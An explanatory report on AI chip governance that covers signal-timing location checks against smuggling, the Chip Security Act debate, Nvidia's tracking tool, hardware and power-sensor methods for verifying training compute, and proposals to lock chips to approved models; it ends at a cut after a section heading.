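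## Attestation of where a chip is

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has few ways to check where a chip goes after it is sold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The article introduces a report on location verification by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Location verification uses signal timing, inspection or certification to check where an exported chip is.

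Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common smuggling route. A shell company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, has too few resources to follow many of these shipments.

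### How signal timing limits a chip's distance

The most discussed technical method combines attestation with a clock:

1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key in its hardware and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops timing and checks the signature against that chip's public key.

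The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the round-trip time sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2

The distance to the chip, d, is at most vt/2, where v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds. Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 km per second, so the signal could have traveled 2,000 km in total, and the chip is at most 1,000 km away. At the speed of light in air, about 300,000 km per second, the limit is 1,500 km. The larger figure is safer because a smuggler could set up a radio or laser link that is faster than fiber.

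If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, a valid reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in mainland China or on the island of Hainan, both more than 1,800 km away. If the landmark is in Hanoi, about 130 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out.

The chip also needs time to compute the signature. If signing takes 6 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for only 4, and the fiber limit falls to 400 km. But the landmark can safely subtract the 6 milliseconds only if nobody can make the chip sign faster. If the landmark counts the whole delay as travel time, the limit is looser but still correct.

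An operator can't make a distant chip seem closer by delaying its reply. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that added delay expands the area where the chip might be, which would look suspicious. Holding the reply for another 10 milliseconds would raise the chip's maximum possible distance from 1,500 km to 3,000 km. GPS signals, by contrast, are too easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data center, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

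### What a timely reply does not show

The timing shows where the key is. If someone extracted the key from a chip in China and put it in a computer in Malaysia, the landmark in Kuala Lumpur would receive a valid reply on time. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

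It also reports CSET's finding that timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, so it cannot reliably distinguish neighboring data centers. A signal in fiber takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back, and ordinary network delays can easily be longer than that. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is what export enforcement mostly needs.

Missing replies are a bigger problem. A chip that does not respond could be in China, but it could also be broken, offline or still in its box. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that timing gives little information during shipping and warehousing. That gap is serious because smugglers typically divert chips in transit. IAPS suggests using timing as a first check, followed by video or on-site inspections when something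 looks wrong.

Timing also cannot show who is using a chip. If the Nvidia chips that Moonshot allegedly used in Thailand were licensed to be there, they could have passed every location check while the company used them over the internet. In November 2026 BIS issued separate rules on remote access. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

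### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House text, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act*, would have required location verification on every covered chip before export, starting within 180 days, but did not specify a method.

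On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute by 42 votes to 0. The new version allowed a year instead of 180 days and made inspections an alternative to technical checks. On 28 June Rep. Bill Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists these permitted mechanisms:

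- Periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips should be.
- Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organization that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable.
- Signal timing from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
- Any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

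The company statements that the amendment calls "attestations" are certifications by people, not signed proofs from hardware. Only signal timing necessarily involves the chip. A data center that keeps its machines offline could use audits instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, emphasizes this flexibility.

The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and could require different ones in different regions or from different companies. An American cloud company could probably certify the location of the chips in its own Malaysian data center, while a Malaysian competitor would need the Secretary of Commerce to recognize it as reliable, or would have to accept audits or timing-based location checks.

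| | House bill, May 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion, within one year |
| Earlier steps | None | Report to Congress within 210 days and draft rules within 270 days |
| Reporting | License holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern |
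| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years, then annually for three years |
| Further requirements | Commerce must impose mechanisms it finds appropriate within two years of the study | Commerce may impose "enhanced" mechanisms within two years of a study |

The 2025 text required a company to report only if it learned of a problem, but under the amendment Commerce could require a report because proof was missing, after allowing reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. An honest operator with faulty firmware might therefore have to report to BIS. The amendment does not require a chip to stop working when a check fails.

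Both texts would let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The amendment would also let the Secretary waive its requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if three conditions were all met: the requirements placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, they conflicted with national security interests, and existing export-control powers had not dealt adequately with the problems caused by large numbers of foreign chips outside the rules.

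In the LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits. An operator who knew when the inspectors were coming could move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also considers the deadlines too long. Commerce could address both complaints without a change to the bill, because the deadlines are upper limits and periodic audits can be unannounced.

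The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee version of the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each. CBO also expects companies to spend less on supplying information to Commerce than $214 million a year, the threshold for a major private-sector mandate. This does not include the cost of the mechanisms themselves, because budget law does not count export license conditions as mandates.

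*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defense bill by mid-October. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. In the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) called for a defense bill that would not harm the AI chip industry. Rehman wrote on 18 November that the Act was still under negotiation, with final text expected in December, and it was still a proposal at the end of November.

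### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has opposed the Act from the start. According to Transformer, the association joined other trade groups in July 2025 in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements. The groups wanted a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

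The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that working prototypes already exist on Nvidia's H100 chips, and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". It also objects to the trade groups' demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, because only a global deployment could provide that validation.

As supporters say, recent data-center chips can already sign a proof of their identity, and the timing needs only an ordinary server. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

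That estimate looks low for a worldwide system. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The H100 demonstration used servers rented from Google, so existing data centers might supply the landmarks more cheaply. Even the highest figure would be small for an industry whose largest company earns tens of billions of dollars a quarter.

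The industry's better argument is that a demonstration on a few machines with cooperative owners doesn't show how often chips in permitted locations would fail the check because of congested networks, replaced parts or faulty firmware. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a check of 1 million such chips would produce 10,000 false alarms, which BIS would have to investigate with about ten additional employees.

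Some critics also argued that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, far longer than the 180 days in the original bill. IAPS thought a system that used existing features might take as little as six months. The June amendment largely avoids this problem because it does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware.

### Nvidia's public and private positions

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

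Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes an interview that Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, gave to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia said "yeah, of course we can do this", but that the company never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

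Foster supports the bill and is the only source for these conversations, but the account is plausible because Nvidia itself has described the technology as feasible. The account also does not necessarily contradict the Semiconductor Industry Association. Nvidia could believe it can build the system while the association doubts that every member can, or that the system would work reliably everywhere.

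Nvidia was still playing down the problem in October, when it told the magazine that governments and media had found "insignificant diversion" of controlled products. On 30 November it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, which it calls neoclouds, to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said this would help combat smuggling and diversion. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Three days later Huang acknowledged in Senate testimony that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026).

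Fleet Intelligence uses server reports and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin says the tool is free and open source, and that it also monitors the chips' health and uses cryptography to verify their integrity. It covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers reportedly took into China in two years. Voltgrid News reports that the tool's attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the older H100s that vendors in Shenzhen were openly selling in 2025.

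Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse. If it withholds chips from them, it will have created an attestation mandate by contract before Congress has passed one. Small cloud companies would have little choice, because few suppliers offer comparable chips. Some may welcome the requirement. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American seller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips, but also worried about the US "vilifying an entire region".

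### Kill switches and Chinese suspicion

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. American proposals to track chips seem to have contributed to the regulator's concern. Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors or "kill switches" (functions for disabling a chip remotely) and argued that adding either would be a bad idea.

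A timing check only requires the chip to sign a number, so it needs no backdoor or kill switch, and it does not reveal the data the chip is processing. A kill switch is much more dangerous, because anyone who learned how to operate it could shut down other people's computers. Nvidia is therefore right to object to kill switches, but that objection is not a good argument against timing checks.

Customers abroad may not accept this distinction. They would have to trust that firmware written by an American company under an American legal duty did nothing else, and few could check. Transformer describes the fear that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. The sponsors hope for the opposite effect. Their bill would have Commerce consider looser export limits for chips that include security mechanisms, so countries willing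 to accept the checks might buy more chips.

### Effects on open-weight models

A location check does not depend on which model a chip is running. The landmark records which chip replied and how quickly, but receives no hash of the weights or description of the program. A hospital in Jakarta could run Kimi K3, a fine-tuned derivative or its own model, and its chips would return the same kind of reply.

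The June amendment also excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centers, so it would not affect someone running a small model on a laptop or gaming PC. It does not direct the Secretary to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. The requirements would fall mostly on cloud companies, universities and governments abroad that buy data-center chips, some of which need them to run the largest open models. These buyers might pay more for hosting or wait longer for hardware, but they could also benefit if the checks persuaded the US government to approve more exports.

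The Act could have a larger effect on which open models exist. Chinese companies publish the best ones, and some of these companies may depend on smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. If location checks reduced smuggling, these companies would have less computing power for training, and their future models might be weaker or arrive later. The models they had already published would remain available and run as before.

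### Could location checks lead to wider control?

The worry for users of open models is that a system for checking where chips are would give a government most of what it needs to check which models they run. Both kinds of check need a key in every chip, firmware that answers challenges, servers that verify the answers and a record of who has which chip. A model check would also need a way to measure what the chip is running, a list of acceptable models and a penalty for failing.

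The original bill gave good reason for this worry. It would have required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip was computing, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. If the Secretary found such a mechanism appropriate, Commerce would have had to mandate it on exported chips. The Secretary could also have chosen mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective, not just to stop smuggling.

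The June amendment is much narrower. It no longer mentions workload verification or changing a chip's functions, and the purposes it lists for enhanced mechanisms are mainly export compliance, diversion and smuggling. But Commerce would still study "any other method" the Secretary considered appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, which the amendment does not define. Commerce could perhaps argue that running a prohibited model broke the conditions of an export license, although nothing in the text suggests that Congress intends this.

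The protection against kill switches is also limited, because on a literal reading the June text would not forbid the Secretary from requiring one. It provides only that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the draft bill more strongly, as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process.

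Courts might offer challengers limited help. Libraries and consumer groups defeated the broadcast flag by persuading judges that the FCC lacked the authority to require it. The June amendment applies a section of export law that exempts decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions for court review. Challengers could probably still raise constitutional objections or argue that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers, but their case would be harder than the one against the broadcast flag.

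There are also practical reasons to doubt that the Act would build the channel. Commerce could accept audits and company certifications, which add no new software to the chip. And where chips can already sign proofs of their identity, much of the technical foundation exists whether or not the Act passes. Fleet Intelligence already does more than check timing. It collects reports on the chips' condition and verifies their integrity, though Nvidia has not announced any plan to use it for approving models.

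The clearest evidence that controls might widen comes from Foster. Before the Act was introduced in 2025, Foster told Reuters of a plan for rules that would track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act left out the second part, but in November 2026 Foster promised a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. The system would check the license before the chip could connect. This would add the penalty that location checks lack, but it would still license the chip, not the model, and Congress would have to pass it separately.

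## Attestation of how much computing a training run used

A location check cannot show what a chip is computing. Some researchers want chips, or sensors attached to them, to show how much computing their owners use to train AI models. A government could then restrict the largest training runs without relying on developers' own figures.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it roughly indicates how capable the model will be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the proposals, lists three reasons why training compute suits regulators: large runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can notice, governments can withhold advanced chips, and the operations can be counted.

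The EU relies on developers' figures to apply its systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order also relied on developers' figures, requiring them to report large runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures.

### What a verifier would need to know

An outsider can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and pass 10²⁵ total operations in about 29 days.

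The estimate is only as accurate as the company's account of what the chips were doing. In *Part II* of a report on verifiable chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) give the example of a developer who claims to use 20% of a data center for training and the rest for answering users, when the whole center is training one model. The company above could make the same false claim and report only 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU threshold. It could also describe one long run as several unrelated ones.

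A verifier would need to know how many chips the company has, how many operations they performed, and which operations contributed to the same model. It would also need some assurance that the company has no other chips.

### Early proposals

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training and record a hash of each one. The developer would later give inspectors the snapshots, data and code. The inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of the training to check that one snapshot led to the next. Shavit suggested doing this on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted, but acknowledged that a secure and efficient procedure still needed research.

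In January 2024, two American think tanks developed the idea of controls built into chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) described chips that would need a regularly renewed license to keep working. RAND pointed out that the H100 already has counters for the operations it performs. Under one scheme in RAND's report, a chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed when its license expired. Under another, a chip could exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of approved chips, so owners could not easily assemble a large cluster.

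Ansari considers the existing counters the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these ideas in a design called flexHEG. An AI chip and its memory would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor, the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, where it could inspect the data and instructions passing through. It would also sign statements about what the chip had done.

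If someone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase the signing key. It could also destroy the chip, for example by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. The design would be open source so that rival governments could check it for backdoors.

An owner could use the guarantee processor only to prove things to others, or the processor could enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The chip's owner, one government or a group of governments could have the power to set and change those rules. Petrie and Aarne describe a voting system in which an update takes effect only if enough of the named parties sign it. If there are five governments and at least three must sign, no single government could impose a rule or block one. An update could also change who votes on later updates.

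The guarantee processor could stop the chip from working unless the owner installed an update every few months. Whoever controlled the updates could impose new conditions on hardware that people already owned. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge "significant potential for abuse" and argue that requiring several states to agree would reduce it. They also argue that a version without enforcement would give governments no coercive power they lack today. This is true of the chip itself, but a government could still order every owner to supply the proofs.

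### Counting operations across many chips

Large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so adding up the chips' totals can count the same operations more than once. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations between them.

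In Petrie and Aarne's method, each guarantee processor keeps a separate entry for every chip that has contributed and sends the whole list along with the data. Chip A's list would then show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. Even with a million contributing chips, the list would be only about 30 megabytes. The processors could reduce it to a signed statement that the run used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure.

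A developer might try to restart the count by saving a partly trained model and loading it later as if it were new data. To prevent this, the system could accept large amounts of outside data only after an auditor had inspected it or after a long delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ in ten consecutive runs would spend more than two years waiting.

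### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026. These 11 matter most for checking training:

| Mechanism | Rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable now | Leave out privately owned machines |
| Recognizing training from usage data | Deployable now if operators cooperate | Operators may disguise their work |
| Monitoring power use | Deployable now for rough detection | Other heavy computing can look similar |
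| Inspecting data centers | Deployable now | Needs many inspectors and is not continuous |
| Checking cloud customers' identities | Near-term | Customers can divide work among companies |
| Attestation by trusted execution environments | Needs research and development | Worked for single AI chips but not large clusters |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
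| Proof of training from snapshots | Needs research and development | No provably secure procedure |
| FlexHEG guarantees | Needs research and development | Nobody had built the full design or tested it against physical attack |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development | New chips take years to replace old ones |
| Joint approval of each run by several parties | Speculative | No prototype or agreed way to manage the keys |

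The other nine include export controls, which governments already use, and chip registries, which Ansari rates as near-term. Across the full list, the mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are generally the least developed.

CNAS estimated that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to redesign the leading chips, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become obsolete for the most advanced training. If chipmakers began now, the new hardware would therefore start to dominate such training sometime between about 2030 and 2034. The older chips could still fine-tune open models for years afterwards.

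Adding the parts to existing servers would be quicker. One option is to replace the network card, which already handles traffic between servers, with one that contains a guarantee processor.

Firm cost estimates are scarce. An off-switch design by James Petrie would use 10,000 small security circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each, or about 0.5% of an H100's transistors in total. Ansari doubts that such small circuits could include adequate protection against physical attacks. For the whole system, Petrie and Aarne guess only at what data-center operators might tolerate, which they put at a cost increase of 1–2% ordinarily, or 5% if regulations required it.

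### Prototypes and tests

In 2025 EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were developing software that uses trusted execution environments on existing hardware to sign a record of the code and data used in training. The signed record can show that a particular run took place as described, but it cannot stop the developer from doing another run without the software.

Other researchers have tested sensors outside the chip, which a verifier could install without waiting for new hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of computing, five seconds at a time. Their software could tell training from running a model and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Most attempts to disguise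 training failed. One often got past the basic detector, but an additional check caught nearly all of those cases.

An earlier study achieved similar accuracy with readings from the chip's own monitoring system. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's software supplies those readings and could falsify them. The probe belongs to the verifier, but someone has to install it and prevent the operator from tampering with it.

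*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes a different approach. The operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records the chip's supply current during that work, and software flags any current that looks different. The detector caught all 188 periods of hidden training in a day of recordings, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held across 10,000 chips, a verifier would get about 27,000 false alarms a day.

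A more serious weakness is that an operator who secretly trains a model during the initial recording can cause the detector to classify training as normal. The detector may then miss later training without any sign that it has failed. The test also used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

A single power meter for a whole building would be easier to install. Training on many chips makes power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which this pattern revealed at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of observations. The best disguise tested failed at least 87% of the time over a full day. In small training experiments, it also required 93–267% more computing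 to produce an equally good model. The researchers have not yet tested the method in a real data center.

These sensors detect training but do not count operations, so they could test a company's claim that certain chips only answer users' requests, but not its claim that a declared training run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Neither sensors nor guarantee processors help if the verifier doesn't know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that finding hidden data centers is the part most likely to fail. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think closer investigation would leave about a million unaccounted for.

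A data center with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling equipment that satellites can recognize. One with 1,000 is much harder to distinguish from a hospital or office building, and 100 fit inside a 12-meter shipping container. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁵ operations, but the 100 in the container could reach 10²³ in 29 days. A lower threshold would therefore be much harder to enforce.

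### Why a threshold misses most derivatives

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. About two of the six operations produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose someone fine-tunes an open model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 80 novels:

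6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸

This is less than a millionth of the EU threshold. The modifier would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, eight H100s could finish in about 22 minutes if the method used little memory. Even for Kimi K3, which has 40 times as many parameters, the same 10 million tokens would take at most 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Quantization and merging often involve no training.

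A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would apply to developers of the largest open models. For example, Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold would miss most derivatives, including those altered to stop refusing requests. Petrie and colleagues accept that their system could probably govern only the training that uses the most computing.

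Lowering the threshold far enough to catch ordinary fine-tuning would also cover many university and business projects. It would still not identify the dangerous ones, because the number of operations does not show what a model learned. Distillation and more efficient training also let developers build capable models with less computing, so a fixed threshold misses more of them each year.

A regulator could instead add the original model's training to the modifier's total. Every derivative of Llama 3.1 would then exceed 10²⁵, even one fine-tuned for a few minutes to improve its Portuguese. FlexHEG chips might apply such a rule automatically. Downloaded weights are outside data, so a modifier using these chips would probably need a certified record of the original training or have to wait out the delay. Chips without guarantee processors would not enforce either requirement.

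Kimpson's detector, which uses power sensors, can flag fine-tuning however few operations it takes, but it cannot distinguish fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals from fine-tuning that improves its translations.

### Secrecy and privacy

A detailed record of a training run can reveal a company's methods, and snapshots contain the model itself. Governments have similar worries about their military projects. A company that plans to publish its weights has fewer secrets to keep, but it may still want to protect its training data and unreleased versions. Physical sensors could expose secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which people recovered a model's design and weights from signals leaking from hardware.

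FlexHEG's answer is to check the details inside the enclosure and release only a conclusion, such as "less than 10²⁵ operations". Both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a design that avoids this:

1. Devices on the data center's outside connections compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves.
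2. The verifier receives the hashes but not the data. The operator can watch the same link to confirm that nothing else gets through.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random.
4. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier.

If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The design would make it hard to send the results of secret training out through the monitored cables, though it would not directly prevent the training itself. Inspectors would still have to make sure there were no other cables.

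None of these designs offers complete privacy. FlexHEG chips were originally meant to enforce the rules themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues now consider this unrealistic, at least at first, because early versions would need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. Ansari adds that chip-importing countries may reject any system that lets foreign governments restrict how the chips are used, however well it protects secrets.

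### What treaty proposals would mean for open release

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in the eight proposals into categories, and none of these concerns the publication of weights. The proposals would affect open models mainly by limiting which models anyone could train. Four of them set specific thresholds:

| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires a license or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
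| Al Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button" | 10²⁵ operations | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | 10²² |
| Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

A new model the size of Llama 3.1 would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a license under the others, whether or not its developer intended to publish it. The fine-tuning job above would fall far below every limit in the table. The draft treaty would also monitor groups of chips above a limit equivalent to 16 H100s, but the job needed only eight. *A Narrow Path* could cover smaller changes because it would require a license for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however little computing they use, though regulators would still have to find the people making them.

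FlexHEG could restrict publication directly. Petrie and colleagues suggest a possible rule that would bar any model trained with more than a set number of operations from moving to a chip without a guarantee processor. The developer could share the model with owners of approved chips, who could run it privately but not extract its weights. The rule would prevent open-weight release of any model above the limit.

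## Chips that would run only approved models

The publication rule that Petrie and colleagues suggest would confine the largest models to approved chips. Others propose the reverse, a chip that runs only approved models. It would not load any model without an accepted signature. This would restrict open-weight models more than a location check would, because a signature covers one exact file and people constantly make modified copies of these models. This is still only a proposal, but companies are developing a milder version to protect models they keep secret.

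### Locks that protect a company's own model

OpenAI wanted to lock its models to authorized chips to prevent theft. A company has to keep its model's weights online to serve customers, so a hacker who breaks into its servers may be able to copy them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed keeping the weights encrypted until they reach the graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity, so OpenAI could encrypt a model that only authorized parties' GPUs could decrypt. OpenAI said the technology was at an early stage and did not expect it to be flawless, since vulnerabilities had been found in similar protections on ordinary processors.

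*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares this approach to digital rights management. It also describes a more extreme product, a Taalas chip with one model's weights permanently built in. The chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU, but cannot switch to another model.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for locking model weights. Some customers insist on running an AI company's model on their own servers, where the company has no technical way to enforce its contract. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the standard lets the company deliver the model encrypted, with a signed policy listing the conditions for unlocking it. The customer's server requests a fresh challenge from a key broker and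 returns an attestation of its hardware and software. If everything matches the policy, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the attested program can use it. Otherwise the broker withholds the key.

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, writes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the server must also renew its authorization regularly, and that if it fails to, it must stop running the model and erase the key.

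OPAQUE says it has tested the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. As Pogorelec points out, the public demonstration proves much less. It runs the broker and the customer's program as one ordinary piece of software, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Even on real hardware, the broker could not tell a genuine signature from one an attacker made with a key extracted from a chip.

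### A lock on every model

OpenAI's and OPAQUE's locks work because the model's owner keeps a key secret. The chip itself will run anything it can read. A customer who dislikes the terms can run another model on the same machine, and a mistake in the policy affects only one company's product. A business can lock its own fine-tuned copy of an open model while everyone else keeps using the original.

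A compulsory lock on open models would have to work without a secret, because anyone can read the file. The chip would have to block a calculation it could easily perform, even for someone who owned the chip and had a legal copy of the model. Because it would block models by default, every model would need somebody's approval, including models whose developers had gone out of business. The chip would also have to detect that it was loading a model, although weights are large tables of numbers, much like the data in a weather simulation.

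Researchers have described compulsory versions for use in international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses "workload approval", in which a verifier approves each job in advance and chips work only with a valid signature. It rates feasibility as medium, with a wait of two to five years, and warns that the verifier might need substantial access to a company's algorithms. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the chips for a large training run would start only after all parties approved it. Such runs are rare, so the parties would have few requests to consider, whereas approving every model that anyone loads would be a much larger task.

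### The proposal for GPU certificates

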